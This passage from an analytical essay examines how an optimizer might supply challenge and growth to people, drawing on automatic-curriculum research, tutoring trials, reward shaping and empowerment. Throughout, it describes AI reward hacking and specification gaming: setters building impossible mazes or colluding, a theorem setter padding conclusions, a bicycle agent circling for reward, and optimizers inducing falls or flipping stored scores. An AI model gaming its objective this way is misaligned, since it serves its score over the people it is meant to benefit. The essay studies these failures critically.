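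His players also rarely made a game harder for themselves, even though they complained when it was too easy. So designers can't learn how much challenge people want just by waiting for them to ask for it. Players can still be glad of obstacles that someone else, such as a game designer, chose for them.

### Is it enough that the person accepts the obstacle?

These findings suggest four constraints on an optimizer that supplies challenge. The hardship should be surmountable, it should teach the person something, it should not take more from her than the activity is worth, and she should be able to leave. Suits's condition might replace all four with a single requirement, that the person accepts the obstacle for the sake of the activity.

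The acceptance rule works well in some difficult cases. Boyd, who is partially colorblind, has to work harder at some games because he can't tell certain colors apart. He says that a mode with clearer colors wouldn't do him a disservice, even if winning without it would be a greater achievement. He also imagines a copy of *The Count of Monte Cristo* that snaps shut on anyone who reads too slowly, and doubts it would be more worth reading than an ordinary paperback. Boyd accepts neither obstacle for the sake of the activity. If a reader wanted to race the covers, the same book would be a game. The rule also excludes the invented permits, the candy bar and Jones's bereavements, although nobody wrote it with those in mind.

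Of the four constraints, the freedom to leave is closest to acceptance. Somebody who badly wants to stop no longer accepts the obstacle, and being free to leave lets her show it. But a person can accept a challenge without that freedom, as a solo sailor in mid-ocean may be happy with a voyage she can't quit for weeks.

Acceptance is a more permissive test than a rule that hardship must be surmountable or instructive. A club chess player may gladly play a grandmaster she has no chance of beating, as long as she knows who her opponent is. If the optimizer hid the odds from her, she would have accepted a different game from the one she got. A man who does an easy crossword every morning may learn almost nothing from it. In both cases acceptance seems to give the better answer, because the stricter rules would take away something harmless that people enjoy.

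A person's acceptance of a difficulty doesn't make it proportionate. Some climbers go up cliffs without a rope because they love it, and boxers accept blows that may damage their brains. Perhaps the state should treat this as the boxer's own business, but an optimizer that gets credit for challenge would have an incentive to recruit more boxers. Designers would therefore need a separate limit on lasting harm, such as Yudkowsky's rule against broken people.

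Acceptance has to be of the right kind to work even as a partial constraint. The professional golfer shows that people accept obstacles for money, so an optimizer that controlled everyone's income could pay them to run obstacle courses all day. Rashdall's formula rules this out by requiring that they want the difficulty itself. The acceptance must also come from the people who bear the difficulty, as it does in a race. A cancer researcher may love her work and be sorry to see it end, but the patients bear most of the hardship, and they didn't agree to be ill for the sake of her work.

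The farmer would rather have a harvester, but bringing in the crop by hand is still an achievement, and it feeds his family. So acceptance can't be what makes all difficulty valuable. It works better as a rule about which obstacles an optimizer may add or leave in place. An optimizer that can give the farmer a harvester should offer him one, and he can keep using a scythe if he likes it. The rule fails if the optimizer is free to change what he likes, as Peer's exoself did with table legs.

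## Can a machine be told to set challenges of the right difficulty?

Even when a person willingly accepts a challenge, somebody has to decide how hard to make it. A chess coach uses judgment, but an optimizer needs a rule that scores the quality of a challenge as a number. Machine learning researchers have written several such rules, because they often train one system (the solver) on problems that another (the setter) invents. They call the resulting series of problems an automatic curriculum.

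### Rewarding the gap between two solvers

The simplest rule rewards the setter whenever the solver fails. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, tried this in a grid world where the setter placed the walls, the goal and the solver's starting point. Such a setter does best by walling off the goal. Solvers trained this way and solvers trained on randomly placed walls learned to finish mazes of about the same length. In another experiment, the setter pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers let the setter push with full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

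Their alternative, PAIRED, adds a second solver, called the antagonist. The setter's reward is the antagonist's score minus the score of the protagonist, the solver that the researchers want to train. Dennis and colleagues call this difference regret because it approximates how far the protagonist falls short of the best possible score. The table compares the two rules using invented scores between 0 and 1, with the reward for failure set at one minus the protagonist's score.

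| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Reward for failure | Reward for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Under the first rule, the impossible maze scores highest, while under the second it scores no higher than the trivial one. The setter also gets no reward for the useful maze once the protagonist has learned to solve it, so it has to find a harder one.

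The gap rule also discourages needless difficulty if solvers score higher for finishing quickly. Suppose the protagonist fails two mazes, scoring 0 on both, while the antagonist earns 0.9 on the shorter and 0.6 on the longer. The gap is larger on the shorter maze, so the setter is rewarded more for choosing it. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the setter gains most from the easiest task that the protagonist can't yet do. They compare this to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond what a learner can manage.

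They then tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes that no solver had seen in training. On the two hardest, called Labyrinth and Maze, PAIRED's protagonists reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Solvers whose setter was rewarded for their failures reached it in 10% and 0%, and solvers trained on random walls never reached it in either maze.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest. *TRACED* (2025) combines regret with a score for "co-learnability", roughly how much practice on one task helps with others. After 10,000 training updates, its median success rate on unseen mazes was higher than that of ACCEL, an earlier method, after 20,000. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested a trained setter that, like PAIRED's, builds the whole maze before the solver starts. This setter performed substantially worse than every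 other method in the comparison, including one that doesn't use regret.

According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), PAIRED's agents also learned to collude. The setter is supposed to give both solvers a fair test, but it gets more reward by helping the antagonist succeed. A setter for human students could do the same by asking questions whose answers the antagonist happened to have memorized. The gap between the antagonist's score and the student's would then be large, but closing it would teach the student only trivia.

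### Questions that split the answers

A setter can also estimate difficulty from a single solver. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained two copies of a language model together, one to write mathematics questions and the other to answer them. They gave the system no questions or answers written by people. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of the ten that match this answer, then

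setter's reward = 1 − 2 |*p* − ½|

If all ten answers match, the setter gets no reward. It gets the full reward of 1 when five match, and 0.6 when three or seven do. It also loses reward for writing many similar questions. The solver then trains on the questions with three to seven matching answers.

This worked for a while. After three rounds, a small model's average on a set of mathematics tests had risen from 42.6 to 49.1. When the researchers used questions from a setter that they hadn't trained, the average reached only about 45, so the reward improved the questions. The questions also became harder, as the solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's.

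Meanwhile, the answers that the solver was learning to give got worse. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and treated the answers of a stronger model, GPT-4o, as correct. By that standard, the solver's most common answer was right for 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In the fourth round, the solver's average score on the mathematics tests dropped to 46.5. Smaller models peaked sooner. Huang and colleagues suspect that wrong answers limit the method, but they didn't show that these caused the drop.

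The reward also has a weakness in that ambiguity and chance can split the solver's answers, just as difficulty can. For example, 8 ÷ 2(2 + 2) equals 16 or 1, depending on the convention used for the order of operations. If the solver answers 16 five times and 1 five times, the setter earns the full reward for a question that is badly written rather than hard. A question about the result of a hidden coin toss would earn the same reward, for the same reason that random noise maximizes surprise.

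Huang and colleagues expect their filter to remove many ambiguous questions, because answers to these often show very little agreement. Training without the filter lowered the solver's average score on tests of general knowledge and reasoning from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter removes only ambiguous questions whose answers vary widely. It keeps a question with exactly two readings, which falls in the middle of its accepted range.

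*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly objects that this reward measures how confused the solver is, not whether solving the problem would improve the skill the researchers want, which in that case is tool use. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the setter for disagreement among several solvers. That might help with questions that confuse only one of them, but two solvers that follow different conventions will still disagree about 8 ÷ 2(2 + 2).

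### Hard problems that teach nothing useful

Ambiguity and wrong answers are much less of a problem in formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. But Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that a setter that wrote formal theorems still went wrong when they ran it for long enough, so ambiguity and wrong answers are not the only problems.

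The experiment started with 3,323 theorems for a model, the solver, to prove. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, a setter wrote a related but simpler one for practice. The solver tried each practice theorem eight times. The setter received no reward if every attempt failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise, it received more reward for harder theorems.

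Late in training, the setter found an easy way to meet these conditions. It wrote theorems with long, convoluted conclusions, mostly strings of alternatives joined by "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original set, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of them, which gave it more training material than before, but it proved fewer of the original theorems than a solver trained with a setter less prone to this.

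The remedy was a third copy of the model, called the Guide. It scores each practice theorem for its relevance to the original one and for how cleanly the setter has stated it, and the setter's reward is multiplied by this score. With the Guide, the practice theorems kept roughly their normal length and form. Bailey and colleagues estimate that with unlimited training the solver would prove 67.1% of the original theorems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. That difference is small, since these estimates can vary by about 1.1% depending on which data they use. Linking the practice theorems to the original ones mattered more. When the team removed the Guide and stopped showing the setter the unproved theorems, the solver did no better than one trained without any practice theorems.

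The Guide is less reassuring as a safeguard because of how Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions. They did a long trial run, looked at the theorems it produced, and told the Guide to mark down theorems with the flaws they had seen. This resembles the growing list of prohibitions that a capable optimizer can evade, although the final instructions were short and fairly general. The Guide also doesn't learn, and they expect it would have to for much harder problems.

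A more direct approach is to reward the setter for what the solver learns. One way is to train a copy of the solver on new problems and see whether it improves on a separate set of reference problems. This takes a lot of computing, so *CompassPlay* (2026) instead compares how a new problem would change the solver's internal settings with how the reference problems would change them, and rewards the setter when the changes are in similar directions. If theorems full of alternatives don't help with the reference problems, they should earn little, even without a rule against them. But somebody has to choose the reference problems, and that choice determines what counts as learning.

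### Do people enjoy learning or the right difficulty?

All these solvers are programs, and researchers don't ask whether they enjoy the problems. Many psychological theories predict that people have the most fun at intermediate difficulty. One explanation is that they learn fastest at that level, which would fit Schmidhuber's idea that fun is getting better at compressing what one has seen.

In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz studied ratings of player-made levels in a puzzle game, a racing game and *Super Mario Maker*, covering about 260,000 levels and 1.8 million votes. In all three video games, players preferred levels of intermediate difficulty to very easy or very hard ones. The evidence is weakest for the puzzle game, where players rated the difficulty themselves and may have called the levels they liked "intermediate". In *Super Mario Maker*, difficulty was measured as the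 share of players who failed to finish a level. Its players also liked very easy levels more than slightly harder ones, and preferred levels about as hard as the label had led them to expect.

The game data don't measure how much anyone learned, so Brändle and colleagues couldn't use them to tell whether learning or difficulty makes a level fun. They therefore ran two small experiments in which they could simulate learning. In the first, 98 people guessed numbers from machines whose output varied by different amounts, and could move on to a new machine whenever they liked. They stayed longest with machines of low but not minimal variability. In the second, 44 people uncovered numbers hidden in grids. They stayed longest with fairly smooth grids, where one number gives a good clue to its neighbours. They also stayed longer when the numbers were high, although the numbers earned them nothing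 and weren't added up into a score.

Brändle and colleagues take this as support for learning progress, but the fit is loose. In the grid experiment, the simulated learner kept improving longest on grids rougher than those people liked best. In the guessing game, people similarly preferred more predictable machines than the simulation did, although the simulation's choice depends on how much variability it assumes at the start. Perhaps people want to succeed as well as learn, so they choose something a little easier than the task that would teach them most.

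A preregistered study they cite gives better evidence that learning matters. The researchers adjusted a game's difficulty to suppress learning and found no link between enjoyment and how well the difficulty matched the player's skill. If that result holds up, an optimizer that keeps a person succeeding half the time without teaching her anything will probably bore her.

An optimizer that aimed at enjoyment instead could exploit the other preferences by handing out large, meaningless numbers, or by describing each task in advance so that it turned out exactly as hard as she expected.

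### Practice scores and exam scores

Even a designer who cares only about learning can easily measure the wrong thing. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students (in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton). One group practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of simply giving answers. The control group had only its usual materials, such as textbooks. Afterwards everyone took an exam without AI.

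| Group | Practice grades compared with control | Exam grades compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch during practice, then did worse without it. They report that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this harm. The exam figure for GPT Tutor comes from Tech & Learning. The same article quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, saying he had expected that group to beat the control group.

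The GPT Tutor result is more troubling for anyone who wants to use practice scores as an objective, because practice grades more than doubled while students learned no more than they would have with a textbook. An optimizer rewarded for practice grades would strongly favor GPT Tutor, and would favor even GPT Base over no tutor. Students had the chatbot's help during practice but took the exam alone, so their practice grades didn't measure what they could do by themselves.

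Neither chatbot decided which problems the students should attempt. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of problems separately, in a Python programming course in Taiwan. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Better AI Tutors Aren’t About Better Answers* describes a five-month randomized trial with 770 students. All of them had the same chatbot, but an algorithm adjusted the difficulty of the next problem for some students, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

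The students with adjusted problems scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. WSB-TV reports that the researchers compared the gain to six to nine months of extra learning, a conversion Chung called "not a perfect estimate", and that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. The Hechinger Report adds that the students were volunteers, and that those who already knew some Python did equally well with the fixed sequence. So a machine can probably choose problems for beginners somewhat better than a fixed list does, at least in a subject where it can check the answers.

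### Painful lessons that work

Suppose the designers avoid these mistakes and measure how much a person's unaided performance improves on problems the setter didn't write. Impossible and trivial tasks would earn no credit, because she learns nothing from either. Nor would ambiguous questions, convoluted theorems or a chatbot that does her homework. An office door that somebody bolts every morning would stop earning credit once she had learned to open it. The measure covers all these cases without a separate rule for each, at least where difficulty is good because of what it teaches.

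But the measure counts only what she learns, not the harm she may suffer while learning. This hardly mattered in the maze experiments, because a program that fails can try again. A swimmer who fails to cross a cold river may drown. If a strong swimmer crosses it nine times in ten and a beginner twice in ten, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, the same as for the useful maze, so PAIRED's reward would rank the river and the maze equally.

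Measuring learning directly works a little better, since a beginner who drowns stops learning, but it could still favour nearly drowning her. If ten weeks in a heated pool raised her score on a swimming test by 30 points, and ten weeks of being thrown into the river raised it by 35, the optimizer would choose the river. Fear and exhaustion often make people learn badly, and in those cases the optimizer would choose gentler methods, but it would choose cruel ones whenever they raised the score more.

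The designers could subtract pain from the score, but they would have to decide how much weight to give it. If each point of pain cancels one point of learning, the optimizer will inflict four points of pain to gain five points on the test. Giving pain more weight would spare her more of it, but would also steer the optimizer away from hard lessons she might gladly have chosen, such as training for a marathon. The designers can't work out the right weight from the test scores, which measure how well she swims but not what she was willing to go through to learn.

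## If growth is the goal, what stops it from expanding without end?

An optimizer rewarded for improving someone's swimming is maximizing growth, because its reward is the difference between her earlier and later scores. That reward has no cutoff at the point where she swims well enough to enjoy the sea, and there is always a higher level for her to reach.

"Growth" can mean growth in a person's abilities, her well-being, or resources such as money and energy. These often rise together, but one can grow without the others. A lottery win adds to someone's resources without teaching her anything. In his Fun Theory essay on continuous improvement, Yudkowsky mentions early studies in which lottery winners, within a few years or even months, rated their lives about the same as the average person did. So an optimizer that used resources as a proxy for well-being could make someone richer for decades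 without making her happier.

A level is also different from its rate of change. Suppose one woman's life rates 90 out of 100 every year, while another's climbs slowly from 10 to 40. A growth maximizer would prefer the second life, even though it is worse every year.

### Compound growth in a finite universe

Yudkowsky asks how long a life could keep getting better by a fixed percentage. He starts with a joke, assuming that an orgasm releases a microgram of neurotransmitters in the brain's pleasure centers and that each year's best must be 10% better than the last. The chemicals would collapse into a black hole at about 10^47 times the starting amount, so improvement could continue for only about 1,136 years. The microgram is a guess, but if it were wrong by a factor of a million, the date would move by only about 145 years.

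A brain could store pleasure as a number instead. An ordinary 64-bit format can hold numbers up to about 10^308, enough for about 7,400 years of growth at 10% a year. But flipping one bit can multiply the stored number by 10^154. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know what it takes to turn bits into an experience. An optimizer that read its score from the stored number would flip the bit whether or not anyone felt better.

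*A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes a similar calculation about money by Robin Hanson, who claims that a 2% annual return over 12,000 years adds up to a googol, or 10^100, even if there is only one chance in a thousand that anyone will be there to receive it. The arithmetic is right, since 1.02^12,000 is about 10^103. A commenter objected that endowments don't last. If a trust has a 1% chance of surviving each century, its chance of surviving all 120 is 10^−240, which shrinks the expected return to about 10^−137. The commenter pointed out that very few of the Islamic world's many thousands of perpetual charities have survived, and that no endowed institution from Greece or Rome has. This is a good reason not to open such an account, but it is less reassuring about a powerful optimizer, which might protect its assets much better than those institutions did.

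Yudkowsky objected that the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Hanson replied that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. His reply has some merit, because a good novel needs no more paper than a bad one. Yudkowsky imagines a memory card that lists the first 10,000 busy beaver machines, and says he could understand a mathematician who valued it above the rest of the universe. But he adds that nobody could enjoy it without an enormous amount of computing power. One commenter put the card's value close to zero, because even a computer made from the whole observable universe could use it only to answer questions about machines with seven states or so.

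Suppose, generously, that value rises with the cube of a mind's size. To improve by 2% a year, a mind would then have to become ten times larger every 350 years. Yudkowsky concludes that it would run out of atoms after about 28,000 years. His figure counts all 80 powers of ten, starting from a single atom, but a human brain already has roughly 10^26 atoms, so 19,000 years is closer. If value rose only in proportion to size, the atoms would run out after about 6,300 years.

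New territory does little to sustain exponential growth. If a civilization expands in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it can reach grows with the cube of time, so its resources increase eightfold between its thousandth and two-thousandth years. Over the same thousand years, growth of 2% a year multiplies demand by about 400 million. The limit may be even tighter because, as one commenter noted, under current physics the information a sphere can hold grows only with the square of its radius.

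Growth by a fixed amount each year is much easier to sustain. If minds and the population both grow linearly, total demand grows with the square of time. Yudkowsky thinks a civilization could keep this up until the end of the universe, in many versions of cosmology. But people tend to notice proportional changes, which psychologists call Weber's law. If someone's life improves by 10 points a year and she can detect only improvements of at least 10%, she notices a year's gain when her life rates 100. When it rates 1,000, she has to wait ten years to notice an improvement.

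Percentage growth can also give an optimizer a reason to reduce the number of people. Under Yudkowsky's cubic assumption, having a tenth as many people gives each of them only another 350 years. He takes this to show how little is gained by having fewer people, but an optimizer that cared only about how long the survivors' growth continued would consider the 350 years worth having.

### Growth as a moral aim

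The economist Tyler Cowen defends growth in his book *Stubborn Attachments*, which he summarizes in an essay for Cato Unbound (2019). Policies that make some people better off and others worse off are hard to judge, but Cowen argues that the judgment is fairly easy when one option leads to a much wealthier society, because life there is better for almost everyone. If so, we should favor whatever leads to much greater wealth. Small differences in growth matter because they compound. Adding two percentage points to annual growth makes income after 55.5 years three times what it would otherwise have been.

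Cowen measures growth by Wealth Plus, which counts leisure and environmental sustainability as well as gross domestic product. One reader's *Book notes* on *Stubborn Attachments* summarize his rule as maximizing the rate of sustainable growth, but never at the expense of inviolable human rights.

For a government, this is a moderate position. Cowen thinks growth mostly calls for good institutions and ordinary virtues such as hard work and loyalty to family, so it doesn't demand extreme sacrifices. But this is partly because people work badly when driven too hard, and an optimizer that could replace the workers would lose that reason for restraint. The rights would then have to hold it back, but Cowen says he uses them as a "kind of placeholder" and doesn't try to define their scope. Courts and voters can fill in the details for a government as cases arise, whereas an optimizer would treat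 whatever the list of rights omitted as permitted.

The measure also has gaps. A critical review from the Cato Institute argues that Cowen assumes everyone will agree on what Wealth Plus means, although Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows how hard it is to combine individual preferences into one consistent ranking. Cowen admits that he gives little guidance on weighing human interests against those of animals, and he mentions factory farming. Animal welfare is therefore the sort of omitted attribute that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot would push to its minimum.

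Joshua Kim, a respondent in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, accepts that growth should have priority but asks what people should give up for it. He calculates that even with growth of less than 2% a year, American output per person will rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050, and he asks why he should give up spending on community colleges to make his grandchildren richer still. Cowen could reply that compounding makes a small sacrifice now enormously valuable later, but this reply will be just as good in 2050 and again in 2100. If future well-being counts as much as present well-being, every generation has the same reason to invest the proceeds for the next one instead of enjoying them.

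Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, goes much further. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the movement began in May 2022 with a post by a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, favors civilizations that get better at extracting free energy (energy available to do work) from the universe and turning it into utility on ever larger scales. It presents this as following a thermodynamic tendency. It also declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

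The fact that a physical process tends to happen isn't a reason to help it along. Stars burn out, for example, but that doesn't mean we should make them burn out sooner. A defender could argue that later minds, whatever their bodies are made of, might have far better lives than ours. That is a serious argument, but it values energy only as a means to those lives. Cowen's growth is at least supposed to make a society better for the people living in it. An optimizer that maximized captured energy could satisfy much of the e/acc vision without any humans, and perhaps without conscious beings of any kind.

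### Falling in order to rise

An optimizer can produce a large amount of growth without a large universe, by lowering a person's starting point or letting her fall and recover over and over.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested something close to the second trick as a benefit. A stereo that slowly turns its own volume down can give the listener an occasional pleasant jump in volume without getting louder overall. Another said his memory was so bad that he would be satisfied if his wealth rose and fell at random, as long as the swings were big enough to keep him from getting bored. Both may be right about themselves, but if an optimizer gets credit for each rise and loses nothing for each fall, it will cause falls on purpose so that it can get credit for the rises that follow.

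In a well-known example from reinforcement learning, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Reaching the goal by chance takes a long time, so at first they gave the program extra reward for driving towards it and no penalty for driving away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

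A smaller case from Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), shows why. A bicycle moves along a line of positions. It loses 1 point per step and gets 100 points at the goal. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 points for every step forward. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back again gains 1 point. The bicycle can repeat this forever, and its total eventually exceeds anything it could get by going to the goal.

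A more familiar way to inflate growth is to lower the starting point. A school that has to show how much its pupils have improved looks better if they do badly on the first test. In England, teachers' assessments of seven-year-olds served for years as the baseline for measuring progress to age eleven, so a primary school that taught both ages set its own baseline. That gave it a reason to mark the younger children strictly, although a low mark could also come from an honest teacher or a nervous child. An optimizer with control over the pupils could go further and delay teaching them to read.

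### Charging for losses

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to stop the circling. A designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. For the bicycle this might be its closeness to the goal, and for a person it might be her level of skill. When the learner moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the designer adds

extra reward = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

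Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is the change in level, so a loss subtracts as much as the matching gain adds. In Klassen's example, a step forward still adds 2 points, but a step back now subtracts 4, so each round trip loses 2.

When rewards are discounted, the formula must include γ because a delayed loss counts for less than an equal immediate gain. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a person's skill goes from 2 to 5 and back to 2. If the designer rewarded the plain changes in skill, that person would earn 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 for ending where they began. Under the formula, they earn −0.38, the same as if they had stayed at 2.

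The table compares plain gains with the undiscounted formula for several histories of a person's skill.

| Skill over time | Total if only gains count | Total if losses count too |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 2, 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 5, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 9, 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 6, 7 | 6 | 6 |

Counting losses as well as gains means the optimizer gets no credit when her skill falls and then recovers. This doesn't prevent the case in the last row, where the optimizer lowered her skill before anyone first measured it. To prevent that, designers would have to set the baseline before the optimizer could affect it.

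Ng and colleagues proved that adding this kind of reward never changes which behavior is best. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change it, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what happens when a task ends after *N* steps. Every intermediate level appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, and the extra rewards add up to

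γ^*N* Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The learner can't change the first state, but it can influence the last one, so the last state's potential can mislead it. In Grześ's example, one ending pays 100 points and has a potential of 10, while another pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, these add up to 110 and 1,000, so the learner prefers the ending that pays nothing. Grześ's solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

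These papers are about training computer programs, and none of them discusses a good life, but their formula can be applied to one. Without discounting, the total growth reward is the final level minus the first, so nothing in between matters. A woman who improves steadily from 5 to 9 over forty years scores 4, and so does a woman who stays at 5 for forty years and jumps to 9 on her last afternoon. Since the starting level is fixed, maximizing this total means maximizing the final level, and growth is no longer valued for itself. If designers also follow Grześ and set the final potential to zero, every life with the same starting point gets the same total, so the growth reward doesn't favor any of them over another.

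Potential-based shaping adds rewards to help a learner reach some other goal. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with these rewards makes the same updates as one that has no extra rewards but starts with suitable estimates of how good each action is. A growth reward added this way therefore works like a hint about how to reach the other goal.

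Some people will find this unsatisfying because they think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if the good and bad years are otherwise the same. The formula does score improvement above decline, since going from 3 to 7 scores 4 and going from 7 to 3 scores −4, but it gives no value to the climbing itself. Designers could try rewarding only new personal bests, so that 5, 2, 5 earns nothing and 5, 2, 5, 6 earns 1. An old person would then lose no points as her strength fades. However, the total is now her highest level minus her first, so again only two moments count, and the optimizer has no incentive to look after her once she has peaked.

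This choice may be unavoidable. A measure that ignores the path doesn't value growth as a process, and one that rewards rises more than it penalizes falls lets somebody profit from a fall followed by a recovery. Engineers often accept that risk. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct rewards, which don't guarantee against it. Engineers can watch a robot and change its reward if it starts going in circles, but it is harder to step in when a person's career is going through repeated setbacks and recoveries.

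### Growth as power to affect the world

The formula still needs a potential, so designers have to choose what counts as a person's level. Klassen suggests estimating how much reward the learner can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible from then on. By this measure, a person's level depends on what she can still do from where she is, which is a sensible reason to care about skills.

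Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, tries to capture this without saying what the person wants. It is the largest amount of information that her actions can carry about what happens next:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* stands for her actions over some period, *S*′ for the resulting state of the world, and *I* for the number of bits we learn about one by knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If each action reliably leads to one outcome, her empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes she can produce. Someone who can produce 1,024 outcomes has 10 bits, and someone locked in an empty cell has very few.

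Empowerment has advantages as a target for human growth. Breaking someone's leg lowers her empowerment, and teaching her to drive raises it. Random noise adds nothing to it, because if a television jumps to a random channel when she presses a button, you can't tell from the channel which button she pressed.

The empowerment measure counts all distinguishable outcomes equally. Ten light switches, each with its own lamp, give a person 1,024 possible patterns, or 10 bits, while a choice between four careers gives her only 2. An optimizer could therefore keep increasing her empowerment by filling her house with switches and lamps, since each new pair adds another bit. Designers could count only the outcomes that matter to her, but then they would need to know which ones do, and empowerment was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

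An empowerment maximizer might also discourage commitments such as having a child or training for years as a surgeon, because they require a person to give up many other things she could have done. It would also give her too many options, which the *31 Laws of Fun* warn against. A way around a challenge can make the challenge feel less real even if she never uses it, and someone surrounded by dangerous temptations has to resist them every time, for her whole life.

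Empowering one person can also hurt another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) tested this in small grid worlds with more than one simulated human. Assistants that maximized one human's empowerment sometimes significantly reduced another's influence and reward. Maximizing their joint empowerment lessened the harm, but lowered the reward of the human the assistant was supposed to help. These are toy worlds, but the conflict is familiar. If two neighbors both want to decide what happens to a field, an assistant that gives one of them complete control leaves the other with none.

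### How fast can a person grow and stay herself?

Under Yudkowsky's fifth law, people should get smarter no faster than they can absorb the change, but quickly enough to integrate their old experiences. The upper limit would exclude a drug that turned a student into a brilliant mathematician overnight, because it might leave her bored with her friends and her plans before she had found anything to replace them.

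This works well as a constraint. It follows from the plausible idea that growth is good for someone only if she is the one who grows. It would also exclude cases nobody had named, such as an implant that gave her fifty years of someone else's memories overnight.

The law doesn't limit size, however. Even a strict cap of 2% growth a year allows a 10^103-fold increase over 12,000 years. The law also applies only to minds, so an optimizer could keep multiplying a person's wealth or her civilization's territory while her mind grew at a comfortable pace.

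The lower half of the law could even cause expansion. In *Complex Novelty*, where the idea first appears, Yudkowsky mentions only this half: people would need to get smarter to combine what they had learned into more powerful concepts, instead of being overwhelmed by disconnected memories. His essay on continuous improvement adds that larger brains would probably lay down larger memories. Suppose that each year a mind takes in new memories equal to 2% of its own size, and has to grow by the same proportion to make sense of them. It must then grow exponentially. Better organization would slow this growth, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to stop the growth from being exponential. Forgetting would, and people already forget most of what happens to them, so the lower limit may be much weaker for anyone content to forget everyday details.

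Designers would also need a way to tell whether a person had integrated a change. They could ask whether she still understands her earlier decisions, or whether her friends still know her. But an optimizer could coach her to give the right answers. It could also alter her mind so that she integrated changes more quickly, which would let it change her faster without breaking the speed limit.

Even if growth were measured accurately, an optimizer told to maximize it would push it to the limit. Yudkowsky expects that people who keep getting smarter will have to move on before they have explored more than a tiny fraction of what their current minds could enjoy. He compares this to his own wish to kill every monster in a computer game before leaving a level, and accepts it as part of the sadness of a better existence. The optimizer would make that sadness as frequent as the limit allowed. A woman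 who wanted to play chess at her present strength for ten more years would have to outgrow it as soon as she could bear to, unless the designers had told the optimizer to stop at some level of growth.

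## Would asking for every good at once, or only enough of each, prevent the failures?

Designers can tell an optimizer to stop at some level of growth. They could also ask for several goods together, make the optimizer search less hard, or let it choose a society's rules but not the lives people lead under them. None of these repairs requires a better definition of novelty, challenge or growth, which is an advantage because no definition is accepted by everyone.

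### Multiplying instead of adding

If an optimizer adds up scores for novelty, challenge and growth, a surplus of one can make up for a lack of another. Designers can prevent this by multiplying the scores, taking their geometric mean (for three scores, the cube root of their product), or counting only the lowest. The table compares these methods for four lives with invented scores out of 10.

| Novelty, challenge, growth | Sum | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
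|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 100 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 9, 7, 5 | 21 | 315 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 216 | 6.0 | 6 |

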